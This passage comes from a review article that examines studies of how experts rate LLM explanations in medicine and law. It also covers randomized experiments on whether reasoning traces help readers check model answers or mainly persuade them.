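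Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, collected ratings on questions that models had got wrong. Four medical experts worked in two pairs, with one pair rating each question. They saw the question, the correct answer, and answers with brief explanations from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but did not know which model had written which answer. Neither model had been fine-tuned for the study. The experts gave GPT-5's explanations an average of 3.38 out of 5 for logical coherence and GPT-4o's 2.93. They attributed about 60% of each model's errors to faulty reasoning, and the rest to invented facts or misunderstood questions.

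GPT-5's explanations thus scored above the middle of the scale even on questions chosen because the answers were marked wrong. A more coherent explanation may be more dangerous when the answer is wrong, because it gives a physician less reason to doubt it. But the experts found outdated, ambiguous and mistaken entries in the answer keys, so some of the answers marked wrong were right. For one MedCaseReasoning case, GPT-5 diagnosed liver cell injury caused by starvation, while the key listed only raised liver enzymes caused by starvation. The paper doesn't report separate coherence scores for answers that were actually wrong.

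### What clinical rubrics ask

A single score for "reasoning" combines several questions, and raters may weigh them differently. Clinical rubrics separate them:

- **R-IDEA**, which medical educators use to grade trainees' notes, has a maximum of 10 points. It gives up to 4 for a summary that interprets the patient's key features. Up to 2 points each go to a prioritized list of possible diagnoses, the reasons for the leading one, and the reasoning about the alternatives.
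- **CLEVER** has practising doctors compare anonymous outputs and say which they prefer for factual correctness, clinical relevance and conciseness.
- **The Clinical Reasoning Assessment Tool**, which supplied the main measure in the physiotherapy study, covers how well someone forms a hypothesis, plans treatment, and chooses and justifies tests. Knauer and colleagues labelled scores of 0 to 2 "beginner", 3 to 5 "intermediate", 6 to 8 "competent" and 9 or 10 "proficient".
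- **The rubric that Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo proposed in 2026** asks whether a clinician could defend each inference, and gives raters reference criteria for each case.

R-IDEA is the easiest of these for a trained model to satisfy without reasoning well, because it can learn a template with all four parts. CLEVER has doctors rate factual accuracy directly, but a doctor who doesn't look up the diabetes trial could still accept the 38% figure. The 2026 proposal would catch that error if the reference criteria included the trial's results, but experts would need time to write such criteria for every case.

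### Indian criminal law

In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of seven sections of the Indian Penal Code applied to the facts of Supreme Court cases, and why. They prompted the models without fine-tuning them on Indian law. The model they call DeepSeek is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the company DeepSeek had already trained on R1's general reasoning traces.

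Legal experts scored 49 explanations from each model from 0 to 4. GPT-4 averaged 3.91, DeepSeek 3.83, Claude 3.51 and the ordinary Llama model 3.16. DeepSeek's lead over Llama may not come from training on traces, because the two models differ in other ways too. Llama also got ten zeros, some of them because it gave no explanation, and its other 39 explanations averaged 3.97. Across all four models, 174 of the 196 explanations got a 4 and 17 got a 0, so the averages mostly reflect how often a model failed completely.

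The experts judged whether the explanation supported the section the model had predicted, not whether that section applied. An explanation for a wrong prediction of murder could therefore get a 4 by describing a killing. The published examples also raise doubts about the scoring. One explanation for section 201, which covers destroying evidence of a crime, is listed with a score of 4 although it is about a claim for 12% additional compensation. This may be an error in the table.

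GPT-4 also predicted the right section for the wrong reason. In a case about a disturbance at a hospital, it correctly chose rioting but cited a passage about a scuffle. The legal experts had marked a different passage, which says that the accused led a group that assaulted a doctor and threatened staff. The scuffle alone doesn't establish the legal elements of rioting, so a lawyer who relied on GPT-4's reason would have a weak argument for the correct charge.

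The most accurate system, InLegalBERT, gave no reasons for its predictions. It is much smaller than GPT-4, and the researchers fine-tuned it on labels alone. Its average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4 when GPT-4 also explained its predictions.

### The European Court of Human Rights

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases and asked whether the Court would find a violation. The Court's usual test has four steps:

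1. whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom of expression
2. whether the interference had a legal basis
3. whether it pursued a legitimate aim
4. whether it was necessary in a democratic society

The researchers only prompted the model, using three different prompts. The first described the task, the second added an expert's account of the four steps, and the third had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law rated the results for 22 cases, with the Court's own reasoning in front of them. The students worked under expert supervision but were not practising lawyers. They saw the assessment GPT-5.4 wrote for the reader, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's raw trace.

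| Prompt | Completeness of steps (out of 5) | Correct predictions (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.95 | 18 |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 17 |
| Official guide | 4.22 | 17 |

The expert's steps improved the ratings but not the predictions. A program that always answered "violation" would also have got 17 right. Across the 60 rated explanations, those with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for completeness and those with wrong ones averaged 4.20. The quality of an explanation would not have helped a lawyer tell which predictions to trust, although with so few wrong predictions the study could have missed a moderate difference.

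Highly rated explanations could also have serious weaknesses. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding would have settled the case as a violation, but the model moved on to the next step without reaching a firm conclusion. The Court held that the interference had a legal basis, partly because neither side disputed this, a fact unavailable to the model. GPT-5.4 also missed that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, which was the practical point that convinced the Court.

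### When raters agree and disagree

The studies differ in what raters could compare the explanations with and in how much the raters agreed. They measure agreement with different statistics, so only large differences in agreement are meaningful.

| Study | Model fine-tuned on traces for the field? | Raters | What they could compare with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | 2 physicians | Correct diagnosis | Not reported |
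| Chen and colleagues | Yes | 3 physicians | Cited evidence | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Knauer and colleagues | No | 5 physiotherapists | Case description only | 0.12 |
| Hou and colleagues | No | 4 medical experts (2 per question) | Correct answer | 0.83 to 0.94 for coherence |
| Adhikary and colleagues | No | Legal experts | Predicted section | Not reported |
| Raina and colleagues | No | 3 law students | Court's reasoning | 0.09 to 0.14 |

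Raters tend to agree more when they have something definite to check. When two physicians judged whether 300 of MedAgent-R1's claims followed from the cited passages, their agreement was 0.87. In the LEGIT study of Korean judgments, lawyers who scored issue by issue also had an agreement of 0.87.

The law students' agreement score is low even though they disagreed in only 11 of 240 judgments about whether a step was present. Suppose two raters each mark a step as missing in 2 of 100 explanations, but never in the same ones. They agree on 96 of the 100, but never that a step is missing, and statistics that correct for chance give them a score of about zero. Raina and colleagues describe the low values as an artifact of nearly all the scores being high. That is partly true, but the ratings are least reliable for the few explanations with a gap, which are the ones a lawyer most needs help spotting.

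Close agreement between raters doesn't make their ratings accurate. Experts who know the right answer can agree that an explanation is coherent without checking the facts in it. The dementia rationales made predictions worse even though an expert rated them highly. In the Court study, three language models acting as judges agreed with one another on completeness much more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09), but the models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33).

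## Randomized experiments on readers' decisions

Randomized experiments measure the decisions people make after reading an explanation. Experts' ratings don't show whether those decisions improve, because a physician can admire a model's reasoning and still make the same diagnosis as before, or a worse one. The most relevant experiment so far had 101 radiologists. The larger ones recruited members of the public and are mainly useful for studying how explanations influence people.

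Some of these experiments used general reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, and others prompted a model to explain its answers. None used a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces for the readers' field. The experiments therefore test how step-by-step reasons affect readers, but not whether training on traces would produce better reasons.

### Radiologists with and without explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited radiologists in the United States who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a series of image quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses, and only complete ones counted as correct, so "metabolic toxicity"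 was wrong for a patient with manganese poisoning.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. Three groups saw advice from GPT-4, an older general model. The researchers prompted it in three ways, did not train it for the task, and left its mistakes in the advice.

| Group | Radiologists | Advice from GPT-4 | Average length | Correct diagnoses by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
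| No assistance | 24 | None | – | – |
| Brief diagnosis | 24 | One diagnosis, with few or no reasons | 63 words | 75% |
| List | 30 | Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for all five |
| Step by step | 23 | One diagnosis and the reasoning behind it | 189 words | 80% |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those given no assistance (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The brief diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

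The 12.2-point advantage includes the value of getting any diagnosis from GPT-4. The comparison with the brief diagnosis comes closer to isolating the value of the reasons, and it showed an advantage of 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). That interval almost reaches zero, and with only 23 or 24 people in each group, one group may have been slightly more skilled by chance. When the researchers adjusted for differences such as experience and computer skills, this advantage was significant only at the 10% level.

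Another adjustment, for how long the radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote, reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. This probably adjusts for too much, because extra text is part of what makes an explanation step by step.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. A radiologist who copied all 20 of its step-by-step diagnoses would have scored 80%, higher than the average for radiologists who read the same explanations.

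### Did the steps expose GPT-4's mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could tell when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it. If so, radiologists who saw the steps should have repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw a brief diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched GPT-4's. For the list, only matches with the first diagnosis count.

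| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's reasons | Brief diagnosis | List | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0 | 63.3 | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often when they saw its steps (30.4%) as when they saw only a brief diagnosis (25.0% and 30.6%). The evidence that steps help radiologists override wrong advice comes from the comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses, whose readers matched wrong advice far more often. The researchers suggest that the list looks complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. That is a good reason to avoid such lists, but it doesn't show that steps help readers notice errors.

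Errors in the reasoning steps also didn't deter readers from accepting a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists matched it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right. These were different cases, so the small difference means little, but radiologists who checked the reasoning carefully should have matched the diagnosis more often when the reasoning was right.

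By a rough calculation from the percentages, the whole 7.2-point advantage came from cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was right. The brief diagnosis was right in 15 cases, and about 320 of the 24 radiologists' 360 answers to those cases matched it. The diagnosis with steps was right in 16 cases, and about 340 of the 23 radiologists' 368 answers matched it. These correct answers made up 66.7% of all the first group's answers and 73.9% of the second's, a difference of 7.2 points.

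Some of the advantage may reflect better advice, since correct advice on one more case in 20 can raise accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. To remove this difference, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and reasons were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 77.6% without assistance, 89.6% with the brief diagnosis, 94.0% with the steps and 95.8% with the list. The steps no longer had a significant effect, and accuracy was highest with the list, which had been the weakest format overall.

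However, this test could easily miss an effect of 4 or 5 points. The percentages suggest that only eight cases were left, and the researchers point out that the restriction removes cases where assistance made the most difference. The scores are also so high that GPT-4 must have been right in most of these cases, so the test provides little evidence about how readers handle wrong advice.

In a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the steps as with the brief diagnosis, enough to raise a 75% chance to 83%. This is the best evidence that the steps themselves helped, beyond any difference in the quality of the advice. But the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses as equally hard to spot, and the groups did not get wrong advice on exactly the same cases.

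Even if the benefit is real, it could have come from reassurance. A radiologist torn between two diagnoses may accept the right one because GPT-4's explanation supports it. That would be useful, but it would not protect against GPT-4's errors.

The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so one could not have told from their ratings which format raised accuracy. They worked on short written cases without a time limit, which makes checking the advice easier than it would be during a busy shift.

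### Physicians and citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a different aid to checking. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. In the physicians' study, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that the researchers prompted without further training. Physicians saw its answer and the cited passages, but no reasoning trace.

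Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

The following table covers the questions that either the physician or CORA had answered correctly at first, but not both.

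| What the physician did | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians trusted CORA more when a citation seemed to support it, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation backed CORA.

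But none of these comparisons was randomized. Every physician answered alone first and with CORA second, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from thinking about the question twice. The physicians also judged whether the citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the cited passages more generously. The figures for resisting wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions.

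The radiologists' experiment, by contrast, randomized assignment to the four groups, but not whether the advice within a group was right or wrong. GPT-4 made its mistakes on particular cases, which may have been harder.

Physicians had reason to rely on citations. Among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others. Physicians may have been too skeptical when they found no supporting citation. In the right-hand column of the table, CORA was correct in 50 of 75 disagreements, yet the physicians rejected 33 of those 50 answers. A warning to distrust CORA might prevent some of the harmful changes but cause more missed corrections.

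Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these effects. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that is only on the same topic, one that contradicts the answer, or no passage. The same design would work for reasoning traces, with sound steps, flawed steps or no steps in place of the passages.

### Other experiments with experts

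*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two older results that also suggest caution. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained many errors.

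The same paper cites randomized trials by Goh and colleagues that gave physicians access to GPT-4. In one trial, access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In a later trial on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Like other uplift studies, these trials can't show what the explanations contributed.

In an experiment outside medicine, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). Some worked alone, some saw an AI verdict, and some saw the verdict with a written explanation. An earlier paper on the experiment, Lane and Boussioux's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts. The researchers warn that the written explanations may have led evaluators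 to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. This task is more like a lawyer's judgment of commercial risk than a diagnosis, because there is often no correct answer to check against.

There seem to be no comparable experiments with lawyers or professional security auditors. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) reports the closest study in security, which is preliminary. Twenty students and professionals looked at screenshots and judged whether reported vulnerabilities were real, using either a language model's explanations or a baseline tool's output. The study compares two tools, so it doesn't isolate the value of giving reasons, and it is so small that it provides little evidence about experienced auditors.

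### Persuasion, checking and effort

An explanation could change a reader's decisions in at least three ways. The first is persuasion, where reasons make an answer more acceptable whether it is right or wrong. The second is verification, where the reader checks the steps and gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The third is cognitive load, where the effort of reading can leave less attention for the problem itself. A tired reader might copy the answer or ignore the advice.

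Average accuracy alone can't tell persuasion from verification. Suppose readers either accept or reject each answer. Let *q* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the increase in how often readers accept right answers, and *b* the increase in how often they accept wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = q × a − (1 − q) × b

With pure persuasion, *a* and *b* are equal, and accuracy changes by (2q − 1) × a, so it rises whenever the model is right more than half the time. In the earlier example of 100 contract clauses, the model was right 80% of the time and lawyers accepted both its right and wrong answers 20 percentage points more often, so their accuracy rose by 12 points. It would rise by the same amount if they checked the steps and accepted 10 points more of the right answers and 20 points fewer of the wrong ones, but only in this case would they be less likely to accept the model's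 mistakes.

Experiments with lay readers are useful here because researchers can recruit hundreds of people and control how often the model is wrong.

### Persuasion in hiring decisions

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people recruited online decided which job candidates to hire. Participants first studied ten past decisions. For each new candidate, they decided alone, then saw an AI recommendation and decided again. They earned money for correct decisions.

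In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both knew the candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered most to the correct decision. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this score, so a sensible participant would rely on the AI less.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no reasoning, one line of reasoning, or three lines that all led to the same recommendation. The text came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with some editing to shorten it.

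| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, personality score added | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained in the second half (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but those who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. The longer version of the reasoning was hardly more persuasive than the short one, which suggests that whether people saw reasoning mattered more than how much of it they saw.

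The effect is modest, and the last row probably overstates the harm. Reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI deserved more trust, so the groups that saw it had less to gain in the second.

Like these participants in the second half, experts often know things the model doesn't. A physician has seen how a patient walked into the room, and a lawyer may know that a supplier will never accept a certain clause. If the model's reasons are convincing given everything it was told, experts may pay less attention to what it wasn't told.

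### Certain-sounding reasons

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found signs of both checking and persuasion. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions, with reasons that were either sound or contained a planted error. They also added a sentence in which the model sounded certain, one in which it sounded uncertain, or neither. Each participant saw all six combinations.

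Readers accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasons and 86% of those with flawed ones, so some of them noticed the errors. One sentence about the model's confidence made a bigger difference. Readers accepted 96% of the answers when that sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt.

In one example, the flawed reasons included the claim that Miami is in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, was correct. Accepting that answer was not a mistake, because the reader could know it was right despite the reasons. The experiment therefore shows what influences readers' decisions, but not how often they accept wrong answers.

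### False trust in science answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose questions that readers could follow but would struggle to solve. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers. They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, and each person judged eight answers, four of which were right. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

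| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and explanations written afterwards persuade readers to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. The table supports this better for the explanations than for the traces. People who read the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no reasons, and the same share of wrong ones. False trust was highest when readers saw no explanation.

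Readers would have accepted more wrong answers as well if the traces had only persuaded them, and fewer if they had checked the traces successfully. Some readers may have spotted mistakes in the traces while others were persuaded by them, leaving the total number of wrong answers accepted unchanged. The radiologists' results look similar, since their agreement with GPT-4 rose slightly when it was right and stayed about the same when it was wrong.

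Readers did best when shown reasons for and against the answer, accepting fewer wrong answers and more right ones. A developer could easily make this change. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over no explanation is a difference of about seven judgments.

Readers were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They found the one-sided reasons helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full traces in 56.5%, yet they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided reasons than in any other condition. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time.

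### Effort in law school admission problems

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of raw traces, had 559 people solve ten problems like those in the LSAT, the US law school admission test, using a chat assistant. The researchers randomly assigned them to see only the assistant's answers, its answers with a summary of its reasoning, or a full trace followed by the answer. They also chose the problems so that the models were right on exactly half.

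| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Average time for the whole study (minutes) | 43 | 59 | 51 |

The summary made people trust the assistant more but didn't help them solve more problems. People who saw it took 16 minutes longer than the answer-only group, partly because they had extra rating questions to answer.

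The full trace appears to have done harm, but the group that saw it also differed from the others in other ways. Its answers came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, because GPT-5's full traces aren't released, and participants had to press a button to see the answer. The two models had the same score on these problems, but one model's explanations may have been less clear.

The evidence that traces overload readers is weak. Participants in all three groups reported nearly the same workload. In written comments, about 10% of the full-trace group described the trace as a burden, and one participant asked the assistant to "dumb it down". A larger share, 35%, mostly took their answers from the model. People who give up reading a trace and copy the answer may not feel overworked, so a workload questionnaire could miss the problem.

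About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. Developers hope experts will do this, but most of these lay readers didn't.

### Finding planted errors

Readers can find mistakes in a trace when asked to look. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, in random order. Some of the traces contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, and the formats with errors varied between participants.

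| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Chosen as favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Steps chosen by a vote among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

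Plain steps gave the best results. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for locating errors. Since preferences were misleading here too, the low ratings that 25 lay readers gave R1's traces in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment don't prove that such traces are useless for checking.

The differences in false alarms are less convincing as counts than as percentages. There were probably two false alarms out of 26 with plain steps and five out of 26 with a plan. The gap in locating errors is much larger, about 21 out of 22 against 12 out of 21.

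This task was easier than most professional checking. The traces averaged about four steps and contained at most one error, and participants knew to look for errors. A physician reading an explanation at work is usually not looking for mistakes, and R1's traces can run to thousands of words.

### How experts might differ

Experts should differ most from other readers in verification, because they have the knowledge it requires. Palod and colleagues offer suggestive evidence, having sorted their results by how well participants said they knew each problem. When participants said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged 58.9% of the answers correctly if they saw the full trace and 46.7% if they saw no reasons. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with the trace and 80.0% without reasons. The groups are small and participants sorted themselves into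 them, but an expert with a routine case may likewise gain little from an explanation and could be distracted by it.

Experts are also more likely to use their knowledge when a check is quick. A radiologist can see in seconds whether a scan shows a described shadow, but a physician would need much longer to look up the diabetes trial that one medical model misquoted. If explanations are useful because experts can verify them, they should help most when each step points to something the expert can check quickly. The steps did not reduce the radiologists' agreement with wrong diagnoses, which is more striking because the radiologists had the images in front of them.

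Experience only partly protects people from persuasion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

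| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| High | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They were shown no reasons for the suggestion, so the product's supposed authority was enough to mislead them.

Adding reasons could increase or reduce that effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts may be harder to persuade because they trust their own knowledge, or easier if a model uses the authoritative-sounding language of their field. The second possibility matters for models trained on expert-style traces. After fine-tuning, one medical model wrote more like a specialist, but its individual steps were less accurate, and errors in such text are hard to spot. No experiment has tested whether experts find such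 explanations more persuasive than those of an untuned model.

Experts may find a trace less tiring than lay readers do, since they know the terms and can skip to the relevant part. But they also work faster and with more interruptions than people in these experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon 38 correct judgments about whether the share was above 25%, and correct advice led them to fix 29 mistaken ones. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.
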